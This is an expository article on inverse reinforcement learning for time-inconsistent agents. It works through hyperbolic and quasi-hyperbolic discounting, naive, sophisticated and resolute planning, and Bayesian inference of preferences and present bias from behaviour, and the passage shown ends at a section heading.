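# Inverse reinforcement learning for time-inconsistent agents with naive or sophisticated present bias

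## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and why discounting complicates it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a robot or an animal, but people are the hard case. Most IRL methods assume that people choose roughly what is best by their own standards, and that they weigh the future in a way that never leads them to drop a plan merely because time has passed. The second assumption is false for many people, who plan to save money or exercise and then do something else when the day comes.

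Someone who buys a gym membership and never goes gives conflicting evidence about whether she wanted to exercise. Milder cases are common. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Members who had chosen a flat fee of more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Members who predicted their own attendance expected 9.5 visits a month, more than twice the true figure of about 4.2.

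An analyst who saw only the contracts, and assumed that members knew how often they would come, would have concluded that they exercised at least twice a week. The same analyst, given only the attendance records, might have concluded that members hardly cared about exercise. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, though they grant that persuasion by the clubs' staff could account for most of the pattern.

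### What an IRL algorithm takes in and gives out

Reinforcement learning is the field in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions, which are the things it can do there. The MDP specifies the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A reward function, R, gives each step a number for how good it is for the agent before discounting. A discount rule sets how much less a reward counts for arriving later. For the gym member, "at home on Tuesday evening, with a membership" is a state, and "go" and "stay in" are actions. Going brings a negative reward at once (the effort) and a positive one later (better health).

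A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for a good policy. IRL, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, runs the other way. The algorithm receives a policy, or in practice a record of states and actions from which it can estimate one, and returns a reward function that would explain it. For this it needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy, and it inverts that rule. The usual choice is softmax:

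P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b))

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent expects afterwards. The sum runs over every action b available in that state. The noise parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action, and at α = 0 the agent chooses at random. If two actions differ in value by 1, an agent with α = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and an agent with α = 3 about 95% of the time.

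Economists reached the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to models in which a person always does what is best for her, but her choices look random because she has passing tastes that the observer can't see. In much of IRL, the randomness represents error instead. Under both interpretations, it favours neither the sofa nor the treadmill.

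The method works well on suitable problems. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers care about in a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But route choice is an easy case, because travellers experience both the drawbacks and the benefits of a route within an hour or so and face little temptation.

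How much a wrong reward function matters depends on what it is for. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) distinguishes imitation, where a learned reward function need only help a machine copy the demonstrator, from preference elicitation, where the aim is to learn what the person values. A program that copies the gym member perfectly will also stay at home, but a program meant to help her has to know whether she wants to stay at home. Even with ideal data, several reward functions can produce the same policy, and researchers usually rule some out by making assumptions about discounting. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known, and most IRL work assumes exponential discounting.

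### Three discount functions and a reversal

A discount function gives the weight that a person now puts on a reward t days away. Three forms dominate the literature.

| Form | Weight on a reward t days away | Tomorrow's weight ÷ today's | Day 31's weight ÷ day 30's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | γ | γ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | 1/(1 + k) | (1 + 30k)/(1 + 31k) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = 0, otherwise βδ^t | βδ | δ |

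In the hyperbolic form, k sets how steep the discounting is. In the quasi-hyperbolic form, δ is the long-run discount factor, and a β below 1 represents present bias by reducing the weight on all future outcomes by the same proportion. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) recounts that psychologists proposed the hyperbolic curve in the 1960s and 1970s to describe how animals respond to delay. Economists adopted the quasi-hyperbolic version, largely because it is easier to work with.

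Exponential discounting fits even ordinary impatience poorly. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a man who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, he gives a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or 0.026, so he cares about forty times more about now than about next year, which is unrealistic. Lowering the daily figure to 0.1% gives a more plausible yearly factor of 0.69, but the same factor must then apply between the seventh year and the eighth, where it seems too steep. To fit both noticeable impatience over a day and moderate impatience over years, a discount curve must fall steeply at first and then flatten out.

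Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's ranking of two rewards as they draw nearer. Suppose she weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight with k = 1, and can have 100 now or 110 tomorrow. The 100 is worth 100 to her and the 110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so she takes the 100. If the choice is instead between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days, the first is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the second 110/32, about 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the 110. This preference reverses as time passes, even if the offer stays the same. The two rewards are equal, at 10 each, when the 100 is nine days away, and after that she prefers the 100.

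The quasi-hyperbolic form produces the same reversal with different timing. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, the immediate choice is 100 against 88 and the distant one is 80 against 88, so the ranking flips only when the 100 is available immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this form is more psychologically realistic, because experiments that delay both payments tend to find little departure from exponential discounting. They also concede that hardly anyone has directly compared the two curves. They warn against reading such examples as being about cash, because discounting applies to what a person experiences, and someone who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate. The 100 and the 110 are best read as amounts of reward.

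### Why only exponential discounting keeps a plan

The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider will keep to her original plan if her circumstances turn out as she expected. He showed that the weights she gives to future utility must decline exponentially with delay.

Preferences can reverse because the relative weight on two dates can change as they approach. Let D(t) be the weight on a reward t days away, and let a person choose between a reward x on one date and a larger reward y the next day. She waits for y if D(t + 1)/D(t) is greater than x/y. If D(t + 1)/D(t) changes as t shrinks, her ranking will flip for any x and y whose ratio x/y lies between the old value and the new one. In the example above, x/y is 100/110, or about 0.91, and D(t + 1)/D(t) falls from 31/32 at a distance of 30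 days to 1/2 on the day itself. No such reversal can occur, whatever x and y are, only if D(t + 1)/D(t) is the same for every t. If that constant is γ, then D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ × γ, and in general D(t) = γ^t, which is exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, if 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1956 as they will have in 1957, then someone who divides her spending between them in 1956 will make the same division a year later.

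The theorem applies only when the weight on a reward depends solely on how far away the reward is. Strotz contrasts this with a man who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday; the date keeps its importance however near it comes. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved the general version for agents that act in discrete steps, which is that plans stay fixed if and only if the weights the agent uses at each later time are a rescaled copy of its original weights. An agent that cares equally about every day up to some fixed date, and about nothing after it, meets this condition even though its discounting is not exponential.

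An agent that fails the test can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can cash in at any time, with a payoff that rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 the longer it waits. At every step it plans to wait once more and cash in at the next, so it never cashes in and gets nothing. They also proved that if an agent's discount weights shift only slightly from step to step, it loses only slightly, judged by its first plan.

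Reversals in behaviour don't always come from present bias. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) reviews several explanations under which a person with consistent preferences looks like a hyperbolic discounter. For instance, she may doubt that a promised reward will arrive and be unsure how large the risk is. The longer the promise survives, the lower she estimates the risk to be, so her discount rate falls with delay, as it does in hyperbolic discounting. She has no self-control problem and doesn't need help with one.

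### Foresight, and the planner and the doer

The behaviour of an agent with time-inconsistent preferences depends on both how it discounts and what it expects of itself. A naive agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences, and so abandons plans it expected to keep. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later selves' choices and plans around them. A partially naive agent foresees some of its present bias but underestimates it; in quasi-hyperbolic notation, it believes that its future β will be β̂, which lies between the true β and 1. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that was best by its initial preferences, even if its preferences later change. Skalse and Abate proved that under exponential discounting the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave like an ordinary optimal agent, so standard IRL has not needed to distinguish them.

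Sophistication gives a person a reason to use commitment devices, which are arrangements that remove or penalise her own later options. Strotz used one himself when he took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although this meant forgoing interest. As evidence of naivety, O'Donoghue and Rabin point to people who predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet or quit smoking tomorrow, and don't. Neither an exponential discounter nor a sophisticated agent could mispredict her own behaviour so often.

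In an example from Ericson and Laibson, exercise takes effort c today and brings a health benefit b later, compared with taking a nap. Suppose c = 6, b = 8, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On the day itself, exercise is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so she naps. If she is deciding today about tomorrow, it is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = 1, so she would sign up. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described this kind of conflict as one between a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer within the same individual. The planner's preference is her ranking from a distance, with no extra weight on the present moment, while the doer's is her ranking when she acts, including present bias.

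### Why lapses are not noise

An IRL algorithm that assumes exponential discounting can treat a lapse only as noise in the softmax formula. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) object with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

This follows from the softmax formula. If the smoker lights up on 95% of occasions, and her only options are smoking and abstaining, then α times the difference in value between them must equal the logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9. Since α is positive, smoking must have the higher value. Assuming a noisier smoker doesn't help, because a smaller α makes the estimated difference larger. Noise can explain why someone who prefers to abstain smokes occasionally, but not why she smokes most of the time, and more data of the same kind will only strengthen the algorithm's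 inference that she prefers to smoke. The algorithm may still predict her smoking very well, but it will predict poorly when she flushes a full packet down the toilet.

Present bias does not explain all smoking. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did as much as anyone to establish the idea, think that how much people smoke depends far more on their tastes, prices and the peer pressure of their youth than on their self-control. Some smokers enjoy smoking and have no serious wish to stop. An algorithm that always assumed smokers want to quit would be as wrong about them as the noise model is about smokers who do want to stop.

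The learner therefore has to infer three things at once. The first is the smoker's rewards, meaning how much she enjoys a cigarette and how much she values her health. The second is the shape and steepness of her discount curve. The third is her foresight, because a smoker who expects to quit on Monday and one who knows she won't may smoke the same number of cigarettes this week. Evans and colleagues treat all three as unknown, along with the agent's beliefs and the noise in its choices. Behaviour alone can't determine both what a person values and how she plans, so any answer also depends on what the learner assumes about her beforehand.

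## How naive, sophisticated and resolute agents plan

To recover the smoker's rewards from her smoking, a learner needs a behavioural model that allows for present bias. The model can still use the softmax formula, but Q(s, a), the value of an action, becomes ambiguous because it depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which a present-biased agent may mispredict.

### One formula and one index

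Evans and colleagues deal with the problem by adding an argument to the value of an action. This is the delay d, the number of steps between the moment of planning and the moment of acting:

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the reward for the action, with the hyperbolic weight for a delay of d steps. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The agent is still planning from the same moment, so the delay has grown by one. Choices follow the softmax rule:

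C(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(s, a, d))

The delay d is 0 when the agent acts. Naive and sophisticated agents differ in how they predict the next action, a′. A naive agent takes a′ from C(· | s′, d + 1), so it expects its next self to weigh the options as it does now, in advance. A sophisticated agent takes a′ from C(· | s′, 0), so it correctly expects its next self to give the immediate reward full weight.

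The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in this index. Both give later rewards the same weights, but they forecast their own behaviour differently. Evans and colleagues wrote the naive agent as a short program in which two functions call each other, one choosing actions and the other valuing them. Replacing `delay + 1` with 0 in a single call makes the agent sophisticated.

A resolute agent imagines making its next choice at delay d + 1, as a naive agent does, but it then makes the choice at that delay because it always measures delay from the same starting point.

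| Agent | Delay at which it expects to make its next choice | Delay at which it makes that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | d + 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | d + 1 | d + 1 |

### A gym membership, three ways

Skalse and Abate illustrate the three agents with a choice about going to the gym. At the start, the agent can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 one step later. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

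At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. Buying and then going home is worth −1, and going straight home is worth 0, so the full plan is best. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The preference reverses because the weight on the effort has risen from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefit has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2.

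The naive agent expects to decide about exercise at delay 1, where exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2, so it values buying at −1 + 2 = 1 and buys. It then decides at delay 0 and goes home. The sophisticated agent knows that it would go home, so it values buying at −1 and does not buy. The resolute agent buys, still values exercising at 2 when it reaches the gym, and exercises.

Without any discounting, the rewards add up to 13 for the resolute agent, 0 for the sophisticated one and −1 for the naive one. The sophisticated agent doesn't buy the membership because it foresees that it wouldn't exercise. At the start, it would give up as much as 1 unit of immediate reward for an arrangement that forced it to go through with the plan. The naive agent would give up nothing for this, because it expects to exercise anyway.

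Skalse and Abate's general definitions follow the same pattern. A policy is resolute if no other policy does better at any point, judged by the discount weights that applied at the start. It is naive if each action it takes belongs to some plan that is best from the moment of acting. It is sophisticated if each action it takes is best given that the same policy will choose all later actions.

If choices are noisy, the modeler must also decide whether the agent foresees its own noise. Evans and colleagues' agents do. Skalse and Abate's agents value each action as if all their later choices will be noiseless, and apply softmax only to the current choice. This changes behavior even in the gym example. With α = 1, Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent values buying at −1 and buys 27% of the time. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated agent expects that it would exercise on 27% of visits by accident,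 so it values buying at −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46 and buys 39% of the time. Skalse and Abate's naive agent buys 73% of the time, and Evans and colleagues' buys 68% of the time.

In Evans and colleagues' version, discounting also has the side effect of shrinking the differences in value that softmax compares, so their naive agent expects its later choices to be noisier than they will be. If their formula used exponential weights, the naive and sophisticated agents would still differ slightly, although they would behave identically without noise.

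### The quasi-hyperbolic version

With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the agent needs no delay index, because every future reward carries the same extra factor β. Let W(s) be the value of being in state s, discounted by δ alone, if later selves behave as the agent believes they will. Then:

- The agent now chooses the action a that maximises R(s, a) + βδ E[W(s′)].
- It believes that a later self in state s will choose the action b that maximises R(s, b) + β̂δ E[W(s′)].
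- W(s) = R(s, b) + δ E[W(s′)], where b is that believed choice.

The formula for W contains no β because all of W lies in the future from today's point of view, and the agent has already applied β once in its own choice. Setting β̂ = β gives the sophisticated agent, and β̂ = 1 gives the naive agent, which believes it will discount exponentially from tomorrow on. Values in between give partially naive agents.

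In Ericson and Laibson's exercise example, the effort is 6, the later benefit is 8, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. An agent expects to exercise tomorrow if −6 + 8β̂ is positive, or β̂ > 0.75. An agent with β̂ = 0.7 underestimates its present bias but still correctly predicts that it will nap. An agent with β̂ = 0.8 wrongly predicts that it will exercise. In a single decision like this, a partially naive agent makes the same prediction as either a sophisticated agent or a fully naive one.

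### A game between successive selves

Economists usually model a time-inconsistent person as a series of selves, one for each date. Each self chooses only the current action and has its own preferences about the future. For a sophisticated person, this becomes a game between the selves, in which each moves once and knows how the later ones will respond.

Backward induction solves the game. In an episodic problem, which ends within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, Skalse and Abate sort the states by the largest number of steps that could remain. They first find the best action in every state with one step left, where no later self matters. They then move to states with two steps left, where they already know what the next self will do, and continue back to the start. Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the gym example, backward induction first shows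 that the self who has just bought the membership goes home, then determines whether the earlier self buys it.

At each step, the naive agent solves an ordinary planning problem as if it could commit to the resulting plan. It takes the plan's first action, then plans again at the next step.

Skalse and Abate proved that every episodic problem has at least one policy of each type, and that no type needs to randomise. They restricted the theorem to episodic problems because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. In an endless problem with a reward at every step, many plans would have infinite value, and the agent couldn't rank them.

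### Dates, ties and sudden jumps

A naive or sophisticated agent can always choose from its current state alone, but a resolute agent may also need to know how many steps have passed. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between 2 now and 3 one step later. If a resolute agent starts at this choice, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. In both cases it follows the plan that was best when it started, but an observer who recorded its states and actions without their times would see it choose differently in the same state, and might take it for fickle or noisy.

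A problem can have more than one sophisticated value function when a later self is indifferent between two options. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1/2 at once or move on to a second choice, between 1 immediately and 2 a step later. The self who faces the second choice is indifferent, because the delayed 2 is discounted to 2/2 = 1. The earlier self prefers waiting, because it values the 1 at 1/2 and the 2 at 2/3. Moving on is therefore worth 2/3 if the later self waits and 1/2 if it doesn't, and both values are compatible with sophistication.

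Under exponential discounting this can't happen, because an earlier self is indifferent whenever a later one is. Skalse and Abate restore uniqueness by assuming that an agent picks uniformly at random among tied actions, which makes moving on worth 7/12. This tie-breaking rule is a convention, and a learner that uses their model adopts it.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties also matter. In the gym example, exercising is worthwhile on the day only if the benefit exceeds 32. At 31.9, the sophisticated agent stays at home and gets 0. At 32.1, it buys and exercises, a plan it values at 1.7 at the start. Over the same range, the naive agent's estimate of the value of buying rises only from 1.63 to 1.70.

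Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) attribute such jumps to the agent's complete lack of self-control, which makes it highly sensitive to small changes in the tempting options. They note that the jumps make the sophisticated model ill-defined in general when there are more than two periods of choice. The jumps also occur in IRL problems with finitely many states and actions, but these problems avoid the worst consequence because a finite set of options always has a best one.

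Backward induction cannot start when a problem has no fixed last step. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can either take a treat worth 1, after which it will almost certainly face the same choice two steps later, or start a long wait for a reward of 100, which is worth 3.3 to it now. If it expects to take treats for as long as it can, doing so is worth only 3.0, so it prefers to start waiting. If it expects to start waiting next time, taking one more treat first is worth about 4.1, so it takes the treat. No fixed rule is consistent with itself, so every sophisticated policy in this problem randomises.

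Saving problems with no final period can have more than one equilibrium. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts that Harris and Laibson proved that an equilibrium exists for hyperbolic consumers, and that Krusell and Smith then found a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model. In such a problem, the rewards and discounting of a fully sophisticated person don't determine their behaviour, so a learner would also have to assume which equilibrium the person is in.

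### Procrastination, and rewards taken too soon

Sophistication can partly correct for present bias, but O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that this depends on whether the cost or the reward comes first. They studied a person who must do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods and chooses in each period whether to do it or wait. They set δ = 1, and β = 1/2 in their main examples.

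In one example, a person has to write a report on one of four consecutive Saturdays and miss the film her cinema shows that day. The films are, in order, a mediocre one, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp film, and they are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters. A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the mediocre film.

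A naive person compares missing 3 now with missing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, so she goes to the cinema. In the second week she compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and goes again. In the third week she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and goes a third time. She then has to write the report in the fourth week, so she misses the film she most wanted to see.

A sophisticated person reasons backwards. In the third week, she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off. Waiting in the second week would therefore mean missing the Depp film, and since 5 is less than 6.5, she would write the report then. Waiting in the first week means missing the good film, which feels like a loss of 2.5, compared with 3 for writing the report immediately. She therefore writes it in the second week.

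Now suppose she has no report to write, but has a coupon for one film and can't afford a ticket. The numbers are the same, but the reward is immediate. A naive person passes up the first two films because she expects to wait for the Depp film, which she values at 6.5, but in the third week she takes the great film, worth 8. A sophisticated person knows that she would take the great film in the third week. In the second week, waiting would therefore be worth half of 8, or 4, to her, so she would take the good film, worth 5. In the first week, waiting is worth half of 5, or 2.5, so she takes the mediocre film, worth 3.

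| | Writes the report in | Uses the coupon in |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | week 1, missing 3 | week 4, seeing 13 |
| Naive | week 4, missing 13 | week 3, seeing 8 |
| Sophisticated | week 2, missing 5 | week 1, seeing 3 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that part of this pattern holds generally for one-off activities. Naive people never do a task that is unpleasant now and beneficial later any earlier than a time-consistent person would, and they never take an immediate reward later than that person would. Sophisticated people never act later than naive people with the same β, because they are less confident that they will behave well in future and so find waiting less appealing. Acting sooner helps when they might otherwise procrastinate, but it can hurt when they are tempted to take a reward too soon.

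Even a tiny present bias can do great damage this way. Suppose that β = 0.99 and that the effort a task requires grows by 1% a day. Each day, doing the task tomorrow seems to a naive person to take 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999 times as much effort as doing it today, so she waits. If the deadline is a year away, she eventually spends about 38 times the original effort. A sophisticated person would never accept a delay that she knew would raise the effort by more than about 1%.

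If the person is instead waiting for a reward that grows by 1% a day, the positions are reversed. The naive person gives in only on the day before the last. The sophisticated person foresees that she would give in then, so she would also give in the day before that, and so on back to the first day, when she takes the reward at about 1/38 of its final size. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that such results hold literally. They suspect that a person who is unsure of her own β might hold out longer, and that naive people may learn from experience, although people who know they are always late with projects remain optimistic about the current one.

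### When foresight hides the bias

Sophistication can also make a present-biased person act as though she had the opposite bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, and the televised sport she would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. Without present bias, she would choose Saturday, for a net value of 10. With β = 1/2, a sophisticated student foresees that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, because writing it on Saturday would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 to her and waiting would be worth (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. On Friday, writing it immediately is worth 6 − 3 = 3, which is more than the 2.5 from waiting, so she writes it then. An observer might think that she dislikes the work less than other students, or that she is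 unusually patient.

The rule that sophisticated people act earlier than naive ones no longer holds when someone must do the activity twice. Suppose the immediate rewards in three periods are 6, 11 and 21, and β = 1/2. A sophisticated person with one coupon for the activity uses it in the first period. With two, she knows that using one now would lead her to use the other in the second period, for a total of 6 + 11/2 = 11.5. Waiting would mean using them in the second and third periods, for a total of (11 + 21)/2 = 16, so she waits, as a time-consistent person would. A naive person uses both coupons in the first two periods.

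Other choices reveal present bias, because no time-consistent person would make them at any discount rate. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated person can do an activity in period 1 at a cost of 1 with no reward, in period 2 for an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, or in period 3 for a reward of 1 at no cost. With β = 1/2, she chooses period 1. She would prefer period 3, but she knows that in period 2 she would be tempted by the immediate reward. Naive people make comparable mistakes by waiting for a good option that they then fail to take. An IRL algorithm that assumed exponential discounting and was given these payoffs could explain such choices only as errors.

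Having more options can also make a naive person do less. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin model a person who is partly aware of her self-control problem and chooses from a menu of tasks. She may pass up an attractive task because she plans to do a better one, but never does it.

For example, suppose a fully naive person has β = 0.9 and δ = 1, and a year in which to benefit from what she does. A quick repair takes 1 unit of effort and then brings 1 unit of benefit a day. Putting it off for a day reduces the effort, as she feels it now, by 0.1, but loses a day's benefit, which she values at 0.9. If the repair is her only option, she therefore does it at once. A thorough renovation takes 50 units of effort and brings 5 units of benefit a day. Delaying it reduces the effort by 5 and loses benefit she values at 4.5, so she always plans to start tomorrow. Because she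 prefers renovating tomorrow to doing the repair today, she does neither until 13 days of benefit are left, when she does the repair. A learner that observed only her inactivity might infer that she valued neither project.

In a 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin warned economists, most of whom assumed full sophistication, to check which of their results came from present bias and which came from foresight. They later recalled that early researchers had avoided assuming naivety partly because they thought it would lead to "crazy" predictions. In some situations, however, naive and sophisticated people behave identically.

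### Who saves more

Saving is the best-known case. A sophisticated agent, who knows she will overspend later, might save more than a naive one to make up for it, or save less because her later self would only waste the money. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) found in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* that which of them saves more depends on how strongly the agent prefers to spread her spending evenly over time.

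In Groneck and colleagues' basic model, a person divides a fixed sum over a finite number of periods. Her utility from spending c in a period is c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), or log c when θ = 1. A higher θ means a stronger preference for even spending. The economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people save the same amounts when θ = 1. Groneck and colleagues proved that when θ is above 1, the sophisticated person saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as the naive one in every period, and when θ is below 1, at most as large a fraction. This holds for any positive discount weights, including those of someone who gives the present too little weight.

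For three periods, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, their formulas give the following shares of wealth spent in the first period:

| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

The two agents have the same preferences and would respond the same way to the same forecast, so the gap comes entirely from what they expect. The naive agent expects her later self to divide the remaining money as she would like, while the sophisticated agent knows that hers won't. The sophisticated agent therefore values the remaining money only as much as a smaller sum divided as she would like, about 97% as large in the example with θ = 2.

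This gives her a reason to leave less, because each unit she leaves will do less good, but also a reason to leave more, because she will in effect be poorer later and each unit will matter more. With θ above 1 the second effect is stronger, and with θ = 1 they cancel out. The direction of her bias makes no difference, because a later self that saved too much would also divide the money badly from her point of view.

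Economists' estimates of θ lie on both sides of 1. Studies of how consumption responds to interest rates often put it at about 2 or higher, while some models in finance use 0.5. When Groneck and colleagues simulated a lifetime with θ = 2, the sophisticated person spent 0.8% less than the naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. With θ = 0.5, the differences were much larger.

The result depends on each self spending a share of its wealth that is the same however wealthy it is. Uncertain income and limits on borrowing can break this condition. The amount a person leaves then affects the share her next self spends, and a sophisticated person takes this into account while a naive one doesn't. In a three-period model with uncertain income in the last period, Groneck and colleagues found that the two behave differently even when θ = 1. Saving records that couldn't be used to tell naive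 from sophisticated people in the simple model might therefore be useful for this when income is uncertain.

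## Inferring preferences and present bias together from action sequences

In 2015 and 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote the two founding papers on inverting these planning models to infer preferences and bias together from behaviour.

### An agent as a list of unknowns

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five components:

θ = (p, R, Y, k, α)

Here p is the agent's beliefs about the world, such as how likely it thinks a shop is to be open, and R is its reward function. Y is its type, which specifies whether it discounts and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. k is the steepness of its hyperbolic discounting, and α is the noise parameter.

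The learner begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ before it has seen any actions. Evans and colleagues spread the prior evenly over a bounded range for each component and treated the components as independent. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to the actions a₁ to aₙ, which the agent took in states s₁ to sₙ:

P(θ | a₁ … aₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

The left side is the posterior, the learner's probability for θ after seeing the actions. The factors after P(θ) make up the likelihood, the probability that an agent described by θ would take those actions. Each factor comes from the planning recursion at delay 0. Longer delays occur only in the agent's forecasts of its own future choices, so the learner doesn't have to track them. If the agent is unsure about the world, it revises its beliefs over time, and the learner uses the beliefs the agent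 would have held at each step.

The posterior assigns probabilities to whole agents, each with its own rewards, discounting, beliefs and noise, so it can give weight to several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. To find the probability of a particular set of rewards, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the agents that have those rewards.

### What an unused gym membership reveals

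The gym example is small enough to work through by hand. Its rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 a step later. Suppose α = 1, discounting agents have k = 1, and every agent expects its later selves to choose without noise. The learner observes the agent buy the membership and then go home.

| Hypothesis | Chance of buying | Chance of then going home | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
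| Naive | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 |
| Sophisticated | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| No discounting, same rewards | almost 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 |

If the three hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability is now 73% that the agent is naive and 27% that it is sophisticated. The probability that it is undiscounted is about one in a million, because an undiscounted agent values exercising at 14 and would almost never skip it. Each further month of the same behaviour multiplies the odds of naivety over sophistication by about 2.7, so after five months in total the odds are 148 to 1.

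The undiscounted agent has such a low likelihood only because the table fixes its rewards and noise. If the agent's benefit from exercise is unknown, the learner can set it close to zero. An undiscounted agent with that benefit always goes home and buys the membership by mistake 27% of the time, so its likelihood is 0.27. The learner can also assume that the agent chooses at random, which gives a likelihood of 0.25. The naive explanation is still the best of these, but its advantage falls from a factor of more than 600,000 to a factor of two.

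Another undiscounted agent fits the data as well as the naive agent does. Suppose it likes owning a gym card, so that buying is worth +1, while exercise has a disutility of 16 and a benefit of only 15. It values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, exactly as the naive agent does when it makes each choice. Its likelihood is therefore also 0.534, and the two likelihoods would still match at any other noise level and after any number of months. Only the prior can distinguish the two agents. If a learner's prior makes this agent a tenth as probable as the naive one, that ratio will never change as long as the learner only observes people who buy memberships and don't exercise.

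The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them, since the naive agent hoped to exercise and the card-lover never hoped to. An observer could distinguish them by having both decide one step in advance whether to exercise. The naive agent would value exercising at 2 and agree to it 88% of the time, while the card-lover would still value it at −1 and agree 27% of the time.

In practice the learner doesn't know k either. The next table shows how large the benefit of exercise must be for a naive agent without noise to buy the membership, and how small it must be for the agent to go home afterwards.

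| k | Buys if the benefit is above | Goes home if the benefit is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 24 |
| 1 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 48 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 80 |

With k = 0.25, no benefit satisfies both conditions. For larger k, the possible benefits form a band that rises and widens as k grows. The observation therefore constrains k and the benefit jointly but doesn't determine either one. The more steeply she discounts, the more she must value exercise to have bought the membership.

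The table also shows that a uniform prior over benefits is not neutral, because its range changes the inference about k. If the learner treats every benefit from 0 to 100 as equally likely, it expects 42% of naive agents with k = 4 to buy and go home, but fewer than 1% of those with k = 0.5. One unused membership then favours the steeper discounting by about 60 to 1, largely because a steep discounter would behave this way under many more rewards. If the learner considered only benefits up to 40, the ratio would be about 3 to 1.

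### Why write the agent as a program

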